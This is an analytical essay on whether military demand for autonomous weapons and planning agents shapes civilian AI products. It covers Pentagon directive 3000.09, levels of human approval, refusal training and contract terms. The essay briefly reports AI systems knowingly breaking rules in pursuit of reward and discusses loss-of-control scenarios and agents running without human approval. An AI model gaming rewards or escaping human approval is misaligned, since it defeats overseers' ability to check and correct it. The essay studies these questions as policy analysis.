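# Whether military demand for autonomous systems shapes general-purpose and civilian AI

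## What militaries ask of autonomous systems, and how it could reach civilian AI

For decades, armed forces have used weapons that act on their own. In the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters, and it arguably met the US Department of Defense's current definition of an autonomous weapon, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Arms makers built such machines only for military customers. Since 2024, though, the department (also known as the Pentagon and, since September 2025, the Department of War) has been buying from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These companies also sell their models to civilians. The same model may help a staff officer plan an exercise and a shopkeeper do the accounts,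 so a change made for the military could reach the civilian product. People disagree about whether this happens and which part of the product it would affect.

A military autonomy requirement is a military buyer's demand that a system act at machine speed, without a communications link, or without a person approving each action. Buyers often want all three at once, but for different reasons.

### Speed, jamming and approval

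Machine speed matters most in defence against a salvo. Suppose twenty rockets appear on a base's radar five kilometres out, flying at 500 metres a second. The first will land in ten seconds. An officer who had to clear each interception in turn would have half a second per rocket, so a person has to give permission earlier, by switching on the defence and letting the machine pick the targets from then on. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. It exempts systems that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that they fire at equipment and not at people, and that an operator supervises them.

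Militaries want disconnected operation, which means running with no link to the operator or the system's maker, mainly to counter jamming. In Ukraine, pilots steer small explosive drones through a live video feed. Russian units protect valuable vehicles with jammers that drown out radio signals within 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot tends to lose the drone just before it arrives. The think tank CSIS describes a remedy called last-mile guidance in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The pilot flies the drone to within sight of the target and confirms it, a small onboard computer locks on from outside the jammed zone, and the drone flies the rest of the way by itself. CSIS puts the success rate at around 10 to 20 percent without this guidance and 70 to 80 percent with it. These figures are rough, and CSIS drew on interviews with officers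 and manufacturers, some of whom sell the guidance kits. However, adoption also suggests that the guidance helps. Trench Art reports large-scale AI targeting on short-range drones from 2025 and on longer-range ones from 2026.

The software in those drones is very different from a chatbot. Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets to fit on cheap chips, and often start from open-source vision software. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a Ukrainian drone programmer calls the result "task-level autonomy", meaning tracking, assisted navigation and terminal guidance. For a general-purpose model, the same requirement would mean edge deployment, which is running the model on hardware in the field, such as a vehicle, rather than in a data center that its developer can reach.

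The demand for systems that act without step-by-step approval is easiest to see in planning. An agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop, using tools to pursue a goal over many steps. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announces a set of agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. Nobody approves each search or each match between two reports. According to the announcement, Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously, and commanders stay in charge of every decision. But the Department of War (2026) described the project more broadly in its January 2026 AI strategy, as extending "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Neither description specifies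 how many steps the agents may take between human decisions.

Militaries want these systems because they save labour. *AI for war plans* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that staff officers spend hundreds of hours pulling data out of incompatible computer systems before they can start on a plan. It describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that automates staff work, helps draft plans and runs wargames on them. Scale AI, the company leading the project, says its tools will always be under human oversight. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how a US Army corps used the Maven Smart System, a targeting support system, to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. A commander can still make the final decision when staff are cut this far, but far fewer people read the material behind it.

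There is no time for a human to approve the response to a rocket salvo, and a jammed drone has no channel for receiving approval. A planning agent has both the time and the channel, so waiting for approval only slows the work. The demand for planning agents that act without approval is therefore the closest of the military demands to a commercial one, because civilian programmers face the same delay when they have to confirm every step an agent takes.

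### How much a person does

Writers usually describe a human as "in the loop" when they approve each action, "on the loop" when they supervise and can veto, and "out of the loop" when they are absent. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes definitions in which an on-the-loop weapon uses force under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force with no human input. The Pentagon has its own categories, which Just Security matches approximately to "in the loop" and "on the loop". The same scale works for a civilian agent that writes code.

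| What the person does | Usual term | Nearest Pentagon category | In a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | In the loop | Semi-autonomous weapon | The agent pauses before every command |
| Supervises, with a veto | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Commands run while the programmer watches and can stop them |
| Is absent | Out of the loop | Autonomous weapon with no supervising operator | The agent works overnight and the programmer sees the result |

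*DoDD 3000.09* defines an autonomous weapon in its glossary as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The distinction depends on who or what chooses the target, regardless of what happens afterward. The jammed drone is therefore semi-autonomous, because the pilot picked the vehicle, even though nobody can call the drone back. CSIS describes the same drone as proceeding without a human in the loop. Both descriptions are correct under their own definitions, so it helps to ask exactly what the person approves, and when, in any claim about human control.

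The degree of human involvement can depend on a rule rather than on the machine itself. Anduril, a US defence company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", and according to Just Security the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each target. So customers can run the same drone with more or less human involvement by changing a rule, without changing the hardware. Coding agents have a permission setting that works the same way.

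US policy does not require a human in the loop. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for counter-drone weapons, said that it did, but CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* contradicted him. The Pentagon requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase without an agreed definition. An article in War on the Rocks defends that approach on the ground that "loop" language implies continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons lack because people exercise their judgment before launch. This is a fair description of a missile, but it is less helpful for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, because there is no single launch for a person to judge beforehand.

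The weapons directive may not cover planning agents, which propose courses of action, at all. It excludes cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon, and it is unclear where such agents would fall, according to Just Security. President Trump ordered an updated directive in June 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

### What a general-purpose AI product consists of

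An AI product has several layers, and a military buyer could ask for a change in any of them.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the developer trains a very large neural network to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of writing and code. After each batch, the developer adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce its errors. The resulting model has absorbed a lot of information but has no consistent way of responding, so it will continue a threat as fluently as a recipe.

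After a model's initial training, people, or other models working from written guidelines, supply good answers and rate the model's own. Further training then shifts the weights towards answers that score well. Models learn to refuse requests mostly at this stage, because the training includes dangerous requests for which the preferred answer is to decline. This stage also affects how readily a model continues a long task without stopping to check with the user. Because the effects are spread through the weights, a developer cannot simply switch refusals off for one customer and has to train a variant or give the model different instructions.

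Safety filters are separate programs that scan users' input and the model's output and block some of it. The developer usually runs them on its own servers and can tighten or loosen them within hours. A copy of the model on a disconnected vehicle has only the filters that were installed with it.

Tools and agent software let a model that produces text take actions. The model outputs a command, the software runs it and feeds the result back, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Human authorization in a civilian agent is largely a rule in that software about which commands may run at once and which must wait for a person's approval.

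A developer's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models, but a customer with enough leverage can negotiate the terms. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, and that Anthropic then rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. An "any lawful use" clause expands what the customer may do with a model without changing the model's weights.

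These parts differ in how widely customers share them. Pretraining a frontier model is so expensive that a developer uses one run for all its customers, so any change it made there for an army would reach all of them. A contract clause binds only the two parties who signed it. Variants, filters and permission rules fall in between, and a developer can keep a separate set for government. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that xAI announced a product line called Grok for Government on receiving a Pentagon contract. The easier a part is to separate, the less reason to expect a military change in it to reach other customers, unless the developer finds one version cheaper to maintain than two.

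### When a change counts as spillover

Spillover is a change in civilian AI that would not have happened, or would have come later, without military demand. Identifying it means asking whether the civilian product would have looked different or arrived at a different time if the science, investors and civilian customers had been the same but there had been no military buyers. The fact that an army wanted something and civilians later got it is not enough to show spillover.

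The change could appear in four places:

- Model behaviour: a civilian model refuses less, or works longer without checking in, because training for a military customer altered weights that everyone shares.
- Tools: software that a developer wrote to coordinate military agents goes on sale to banks and hospitals.
- Contract terms: wording that a developer first accepted from the Pentagon turns up in its other contracts, or in the usage policy that applies to everyone.
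- Norms of human approval: engineers, managers and regulators come to regard less checking as ordinary, because armed forces get by with less.

Norms are the hardest of the four to trace because they are not part of any product. For example, no document records when a manager stopped thinking that somebody should read every change before it goes live.

Spillover, as defined here, can also increase caution. The Pentagon requires autonomous weapons to be tested realistically against adversaries who try to defeat them, and to have clear procedures for switching functions off. If civilian developers adopted such practices because a military customer insisted on them, that would count as spillover.

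Under the test, a feature built to a military specification isn't spillover if civilian demand would have led the company to build it in the same month anyway. The military contract is the actual reason for the work, but taking it away would change nothing. This may look odd, and it will not satisfy someone who cares about who paid for the feature, but it is the right answer when the question is whether military demand is steering civilian AI.

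### A worked example

Suppose that in March a developer's coding agent asks permission before every command, in July an army signs a contract for agents, and by November the coding agent runs whole tasks without pausing. The dates are invented, but the situation is plausible. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO (2025), made awards to four frontier developers for "agentic AI workflows". The Pentagon also has a direct interest in coding tools. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that its guidance on such development took effect on 8 September 2026.

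The change would be spillover if, for example, the contract required agents that run unattended when the developer had no plans for such a mode. Engineers paid from the contract might build the safeguards that make unattended running acceptable, such as a sealed-off environment in which a bad command can do no harm, and the company might then ship that work to everyone. Agents from rival developers with similar models and no military customer would still pause for permission in November, or would stop doing so later. If the company had already planned the mode for the following May and the contract brought it forward to November, the spillover would be six months, and saying that the military made coding agents autonomous would overstate it.

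Other facts would suggest that the purchase and the release had a common cause. Suppose models became much more reliable over the winter, so that an agent could work for hours without going off track. Programmers, who by then were clicking "approve" without reading, asked developers to remove the pauses. The army's buyers wanted agents because they had seen the same improvement. In that case, developers without military contracts would drop the pauses at about the same time, and cancelling the army's contract would not change the November release.

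The timing would be a coincidence if the two events had separate causes. For example, the developer might have dropped the pauses because it was losing customers to a competitor with a simpler interface. The army might have bought agents to sort maintenance records, under a budget settled two years earlier, and kept human approval for each step.

Civilian AI may also shape military demand, with the army buying agents because they had already worked in the civilian product. The CDAO describes its method as a "commercial-first approach", so this possibility is worth taking seriously. Evidence that the developer planned, before any talks with the army, for agents to run unattended would support it.

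Most of the facts that would settle the question are inside companies and contracts. Outsiders can compare dates, read whatever contract language becomes public, and check whether developers without military customers made the same change. The last check would be the most informative, but it is difficult because the CDAO made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on the same day, which leaves few American frontier developers for comparison.

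## The view that defence demand shapes general-purpose AI

With so few developers left for comparison, people who think that military buyers are changing civilian AI argue mostly from how the business works. Their case rests on four premises:

1. Military buyers reward speed and independence from human approval.
2. The same companies, models and engineers serve military and civilian customers.
3. What a developer builds or concedes for one customer is cheap to extend to others.
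4. A restraint that a developer drops for one customer is hard to defend elsewhere.

No single writer defends all four, and the argument can hold even if part of it is wrong. Civilian developers could copy a military feature or follow a military precedent, and either could happen without the other.

### Military buyers reward speed and independence

AI safety writers have done the most to defend this premise. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) argue that faster warfare and reliance on AI reinforce each other. AI systems process battlefield information faster than people can, which speeds up the fighting. Commanders who wait for human judgment fall behind, so they hand more decisions to AI, which speeds up the fighting further.

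Hendrycks and colleagues think this pressure persists even when leaders understand the danger. They imagine leaders who see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman weapons if they automate, and a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they don't. If automating removed the risk of defeat entirely, a leader who wanted to minimise expected harm would automate unless losing control were more than 9.9 times as bad as defeat (0.99 divided by 0.10). A leader who expects defeat to destroy the nation may not think losing control would be that much worse. The enemy reasons the same way, so both sides automate and neither gains much. The numbers are invented, and few real choices are so stark.

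*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) applies a similar argument to agents built on language models. These agents appeal to armed forces partly because they can work out what to look into next and what an ambiguous report means. Officers used to do both, so a buyer who wants these features has to give up some human judgment. The paper objects only to a subset of agents and says that others may be compatible with human control.

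The best objection comes from military history. Brookings (2020) points out that when armed forces substituted machines for people, first in projecting power and then in intelligence, the remaining human skills tended to become more important, and people moved to other parts of the decision process. On this view, an army could buy systems that search faster and still want more human judgment about the results. The army corps that used 20 people for work that had once taken 2,000 doesn't fit this pattern neatly, although each of the 20 may be exercising more judgment than before.

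How buyers score bids would show whether the premise is right. It is right if, of two equally accurate planning agents, the one that pauses for approval loses because it pauses. It is only half right if buyers pay for speed but require an approval step in the specification.

Even if this premise is right, it doesn't show that military demand shapes civilian AI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a corporate race alongside the military one, with non-military examples such as the Ford Pinto, which Ford planned to design and build in 25 months and which had a fuel tank prone to explode. If commercial competition alone pushes developers to do less safety checking, military demand may add nothing.

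Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that an American race with China towards artificial general intelligence risks a "race to the bottom" on safety practices and their regulation, which would affect civilian developers too. But they describe rivalry between states as the cause. A government could deregulate AI to beat China without buying any military agents, so their argument supports spillover from defence demand only where military buyers are part of the pressure.

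### The same companies serve both markets

This was less true twenty years ago. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes serious distrust between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley, and in October 2024 the chief technology officer of Palantir, a data and defence company, was still campaigning to reunite them. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, says that defence and dual-use technology is booming and that the boundary between civil and military work is blurring. According to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), the gap between civilian and military applications is "unusually small" in modern AI.

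*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published by The Intercept, draws on the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four frontier developers, which reporters obtained. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in military conflict, told the reporters that engineers were "working in lockstep with the department of war" on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She concluded from the contracts that the companies were much more closely integrated into military AI development than people had understood, and she doubted the limits they say they have placed on it. One stated aim of the contracts, "iterative refinement of frontier AI models", suggests that the work could affect models that everyone uses. Goodfriend's concern, though, is what the companies do for the military, which leaves open whether that work affects civilian AI.

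The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, has mostly described how civilian AI shapes military systems, rather than the reverse. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) explains how developers and militaries take a commercial model, trained partly on civilians' personal information, and train it further on military data for intelligence, surveillance and targeting. This further training produces a separate military copy and does not change the civilian model.

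Khlaaf and colleagues also argue that using commercial models is dangerous for the military, because nobody can fully trace the data and labour behind them and an attack that works on the public version of a model may work on the military one. They suggest that governments may need to insulate military systems from commercial models and assess whether models built only for military use are feasible. If the Pentagon insulated its systems in this way, it would also close one of the main routes by which military demand could influence civilian AI.

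Developers' records of what goes into each training run would show how much the defence and civilian markets share. Secrecy rules should keep classified material out of a public model, but developers can reuse unclassified test sets and code, and engineers can apply what they have learned to other projects. If none of this reaches the next civilian release, the military and civilian products share little beyond an owner and the earlier model both were built from.

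### Extending a feature is cheap

Once a developer has written software that lets an agent run unattended, supplying it to a second customer adds little beyond support costs and legal risk. Surveillance technology offers a precedent. Privacy International's *What is Militarisation of Tech?* describes equipment passing from conflict zones to law enforcement, with or without adaptation, and sellers advertising it as "battle-tested". However, police forces are unusually similar to armies as customers, and an insurance company may not care whether its claims software has been used in war.

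In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) argues that the success of commercial AI depends on institutional conditions that war may lack. Lindsay is writing about using commercial AI in war, but the argument also seems to apply to using military AI in civilian work. An agent adapted to jammed radios and enemy deception solves problems that an insurer doesn't have, and removing those adaptations costs money.

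A developer can also keep a concession to the military separate from its general-purpose models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would let the company build its own "safety stack", meaning the technical, policy and human controls between a model and its use. He also said the government would not force the company to override a model's refusal. The Intercept found documents in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise refusals, but both parties called them drafts and said the final contract had no such provision.

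A more basic difficulty with this premise is that civilian customers still have to want the feature, and the more they want it, the more likely a developer would have been to build it without military demand. The premise works best for features that many civilians would use but none would pay to develop first. Secure environments for unattended agents might once have been an example.

To show that defence demand had shaped a civilian product, someone would have to find a feature that appeared first in a government product and then in a civilian one built on the same code, while rivals without the government contract took longer to offer it.

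### Dropped restraints set precedents

Alexander Turner, who resigned from Google DeepMind over its military work, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) that any compromise in the first agreements between AI companies and the Pentagon "would reverberate as precedent into the future". He judges that Google, which signed after OpenAI, accepted even weaker restrictions. This could reflect the effect of precedent, but a simpler explanation is that the Pentagon put pressure on each company in turn. Neither agreement shows that restrictions weakened for civilian customers.

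AI Now describes a different mechanism, which involves safety engineering. Engineers of dangerous systems start from a risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody must act. They then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reproduces a common scale for these thresholds. Its loosest level allows a safety function to fail up to 10 percent of the times it is needed, and its strictest allows up to 0.01 percent.

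Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism". They say developers have kept terms such as "safety case" but replaced thresholds for specific uses with general tests of what a model can do, and have justified the change by citing a race with China. They also say that a Pentagon task force on generative AI adopted the same approach, and that its work then passed to a unit set up for rapid experimentation. Because military and civilian safety standards are partly based on each other, Khlaaf and Myers West fear that a low threshold accepted in war may set a precedent for policing, energy and border control.

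Khlaaf said in a 2026 statement that generative AI is often only about 50 percent accurate. A safety function that failed half the time would fail five times as often as even the loosest safety level allows. This comparison is rough, because accuracy varies a lot by task and a wrong answer isn't always a dangerous failure.

Khlaaf and Myers West also blame "AI safety" organisations for promoting the arms-race story, and cite an article co-written by Hendrycks as an example. So the two main groups behind this view disagree about its starting point. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that military competition forces people to hand decisions to machines, whereas AI Now thinks that talk of a race gives companies an excuse to sell unreliable products.

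One reply is that company restraints were never the right protection. *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that a public that objects to mass surveillance or autonomous warfare should pass laws against them. Where civilian law already sets a safety threshold, a concession to the Pentagon doesn't lower it. Military precedent is more likely to influence civilian standards where there is no such law. Even there, developers offer the same general tests to civilian buyers, and an energy company might accept them without looking at what the Pentagon did. The influence would be clearer if a regulator or civilian buyer cited military acceptance as a reason to ask for less. Khlaaf and Myers West present this as a risk, based on how standards have influenced each other before.

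### The version that welcomes spillover

The same history can also be read more favourably, as a case of military demand raising civilian standards. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power, developed early methods of risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union. He proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in ordinary life. Khlaaf and Myers West credit the thresholds of that period with making both defence and civilian systems more dependable. Starr's proposal was for civilian power stations, however, so the case is at best indirect.

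For AI, the argument is that a buyer with capable enemies has good reason to pay for software that resists attack. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, has said that AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard their models against exploitation (Stassis, 2026), though a statement is weaker than a contract requirement. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has also funded contests for software that finds and repairs security flaws. If a developer hardens a model for the Pentagon, a hospital using the same model benefits too. Traceability, a record of everything that went into a system, could spread in the same way, because military buyers normally require it and commercial models lack it.

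This version keeps the premises about shared companies and easy copying, but assumes that the buyer rewards reliability. Its weak point is enforcement, since AI Now complains that the Pentagon has not held AI to its usual standards. A good test would be to look for a fault that military testers found and the developer then fixed in the civilian release. Both versions could be true, since defence money could produce an agent that is harder to hijack and also less likely to ask permission.

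### Whether spillover happens and whether it is bad

Whether military demand shapes civilian AI is a question about causes, separate from whether the effects are bad. A mode that lets an agent run unattended may be harmless in a sealed environment even if it began as an army project, while a mode with no military origin may delete a company's records. A model that refuses fewer requests can help a nurse with a legitimate question about overdoses, but it can also help a poisoner.

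Some objections to military AI don't depend on spillover into civilian AI. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf and colleagues worry that personal data in commercial models will help armies and their adversaries choose targets. That would be just as serious if military work had no effect on civilian products.

Safety writers think spillover towards autonomy would be very bad because it could contribute to humans losing control of AI. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) criticises them, including Hendrycks, for showing that such a catastrophe is conceivable but explaining little about how it would happen. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds most components of the scenario only weakly plausible, though it recommends continued monitoring as models become more autonomous. Rendall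 and colleagues take the risk more seriously and point to AI systems that have already knowingly broken rules in pursuit of reward. Someone could accept every premise about spillover and still share the doubts about loss of control.

AI's military importance could also lead to more restrictions on civilian AI. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) predicts censorship of civilian research, monitoring of researchers and less international collaboration. The paper treats these as harms, but people who fear the spread of dangerous models might welcome some of them.

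## The view that military logic stays in the military

A developer can sell to an army without changing what it sells to everyone else. The view that military demand stays contained rests on three barriers. The legal barrier is that weapons come under their own rules. The product barrier is that the military keeps its most sensitive work on classified networks. The technical barrier is that the software that steers a drone is usually a different kind from the software that drafts an email.

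Few people defend all three parts of the case, and they usually state one while arguing about something else. Michael Horowitz, who was then responsible for the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, told reporters in 2023 that such weapons are "certainly not synonymous with artificial intelligence", according to Breaking Defense. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the company's agreement with the Pentagon rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Among analysts, Lindsay argues that war lacks the conditions commercial AI depends on. This gives some reason to expect military logic to stay in the military, although the argument is about military use of civilian technology.

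The adoption of civilian technology by the military is called spin-on. It doesn't count against containment, because the military can use a civilian model without changing the civilian product. The barriers only have to keep changes made for military use from reaching that product.

### What the Pentagon's weapons directive requires

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It dates from 2012, and the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023 with its first major update. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, goes through the new text in *Noteworthy* (Scharre 2023).

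The best-known requirement in the Department of Defense directive is that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the phrase is deliberately vague because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. Other requirements are more specific. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator before continuing. The relevant staff must also be able to audit the weapon's technology and data sources.

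Senior officials review the weapon twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to anyone or anything that isn't a target, that a testing plan exists, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. For the second review, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials then want test results, trained operators, and evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A later version with substantially different algorithms, missions or targets goes through both reviews again.

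Many systems never reach these officials:

| System | Does the directive apply? | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that chooses its own targets | Yes | Twice |
| Supervised defence of a base against rockets | Yes | None |
| Missile that homes in on a target an operator chose | Yes | None |
| Unarmed reconnaissance drone | No | None |
| Autonomous cyber tool | No | None |
| Agent that drafts war plans | Probably not | None |

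The line between the first and third rows is not firm. An operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target, and the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies as such a group, but all tanks of a particular model do not. Just Security gives the example of a swarm of drones sent after a formation that scatters before they arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the individual tanks, and who would be responsible if they hit something else.

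The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* criticises this loophole and the policy's failure to define an appropriate level of judgment. Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the process is in practice. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons.

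The January 2023 text may have changed already or may change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. In Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, says that people already expected an update and that one makes sense given how fast the technology is changing.

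Congress may put parts of the policy into law. In June 2026, a Senate committee approved a defence bill that emphasises human judgment while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, Arms Control Today reported. The bill would require the Pentagon to report to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons, but it doesn't specify what human judgment would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

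### The legal barrier

The directive binds only the Pentagon. If the update drops senior review, a hospital's obligations when it buys scheduling software will stay the same. The directive's principles would also be less dangerous in civilian use than its subject suggests. A civilian agent built on them would stop or ask for permission whenever it was about to go beyond what its user intended, which is more cautious than many programmers want.

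The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act still covers a system that a developer sells to both armies and banks, and a military system that somebody later puts to civilian use. A military feature can therefore reach European civilians, but the product that contains it has to meet civilian rules, including human oversight where the Act treats the use as high-risk.

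The exclusion also gives developers a reason to build a separate military version. A model variant sold only to defence ministries stays outside the Act, while a product sold to both military and civilian customers has to comply for all of them.

In the United States, the legal separation is only partial. The White House memorandum calls for new rules on AI in national security systems and says they should be as consistent as is appropriate with the rules for the rest of the government. If officials follow that instruction, the two sets of rules will influence each other by design. This isn't evidence that military logic is spreading to civilian AI, because the stated aim is to bring the national security rules closer to the civilian ones.

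The larger problem is that these rules determine which systems a regulator or a senior official examines, and were not meant to stop spillover. They don't prevent an engineer who has worked out how to make a military agent run unattended for ten hours from using the same method in a commercial one. At most, the law keeps a relaxed military standard from automatically becoming a civilian standard. Whether the method is reused in civilian products depends on how the company organises its products.

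### The product barrier

Developers do separate government and consumer products in some ways. Product lines such as Grok for Government can have their own instructions and filters, and a copy of a model on a classified network is physically separate from the consumer service.

The June memorandum could make the military and public versions diverge further over time. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer that updates its public model every few weeks can't automatically apply each update to the military's system, so it has to maintain a military version with a different update schedule.

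However, the same memorandum makes shared models the default. Agencies are to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and to commission or build custom systems only where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. It also requires changes to procurement aimed at "closing the capability gap" between the models the public can use and those available to national security staff. If this succeeds, both groups would start from the same models at about the same time. This is the opposite of the insulation that Khlaaf and colleagues recommend.

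Even with a shared starting point, military work affects civilian AI only if something from it returns to the developer. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four frontier developers provide for this. The Intercept found that the companies could receive test datasets for military uses, along with briefings on missions and threats, partly "to inform development / release of technologies". Under an amendment to its contract, OpenAI places engineers with military staff, including in combatant commands. Those engineers can't take classified data back to the company, but they can remember a flaw, such as an agent losing track of its task after the fortieth step, and fix it for all users.

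This shows that military use can influence civilian models, but not that it has changed one. A developer with hundreds of millions of civilian users would probably hear about problems at the fortieth step of a task from those users first.

The most convincing example of planned spillover is in security. The memorandum orders partnerships with developers to protect advanced American models from theft and copying. These may include joint exercises in attacking the models and joint research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". Research that companies couldn't do alone would meet the test for spillover almost by definition. Civilian customers would also benefit, because the research would protect the developers' models and data centers. The memorandum only authorises this work, so the spillover is still a plan.

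### The technical barrier

Horowitz's remark about autonomous weapons holds up well for the weapons themselves. Small vision models like those on Ukrainian drones can follow a target and steer many times a second on very little power. A model also trained on unrelated subjects such as tax law and poetry would be slower and heavier and would add little. OpenAI similarly argues, in its own defence, that models it serves only from the cloud can't run inside a weapon.

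Recent weapons fit this description. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator, using onboard sensors and software. That June, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopters. According to Just Security, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal and use computer vision to prioritise targets.

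The Intercept recounts a New York Times report of 24 August 2026 on the use of fully autonomous drones, guided by machine learning software running on Nvidia chips. "Machine learning" covers both language models and vision models, so it isn't clear from the phrase alone which kind the drones used. But The Intercept links the drones to the frontier developers through Nvidia, whose processors also helped OpenAI and Anthropic grow. A shared chip supplier is a weak connection. Drone makers would have to buy a great many chips before their needs changed what Nvidia designs for data centers, and even then a faster chip would not make a chatbot ask for permission less often.

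An earlier report is harder to reconcile with this view. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used Anthropic's language models in bombing Iran, including for "target identification". The Intercept notes that this came after Hegseth had banned the company's services. Central Command used a general-purpose model, related to the one civilians use to write code, to help decide what to bomb.

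It is unclear how close Claude came to the decision, because "target identification" could describe either suggesting targets or effectively selecting them. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement". If Claude suggested possible targets and officers chose among them, people did the selecting, and even a weapon with the same function built in could count as semi-autonomous. But if officers approved long lists with little time to check them, people selected the targets only in a formal sense.

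Either way, the report shows that language models play a part in targeting. It is much weaker evidence that military use affects civilian AI, because Claude was a commercial product before Central Command used it and nothing in the report suggests that the bombing changed it. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. That is alarming if one expects developers to oversee how armies use their models, but a developer that doesn't know what its model did in a war also can't easily train the next model on the results.

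### Work that happens away from the weapon

The Iran report points to the general objection that barriers around weapons don't cover the planning, intelligence and cyber work for which armed forces use general-purpose models. Just Security makes a version of this objection, arguing that AI in the Iran war already automated or advised on steps before and after a weapon was fired, and that future autonomy may lie mainly in the network connecting weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the software that runs the kill chain as a weapon system itself.

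The objection succeeds against the current legal barrier. The directive may not apply to an agent that ranks a thousand possible targets overnight, even though that agent can have more influence on who dies than the guidance system in any single missile.

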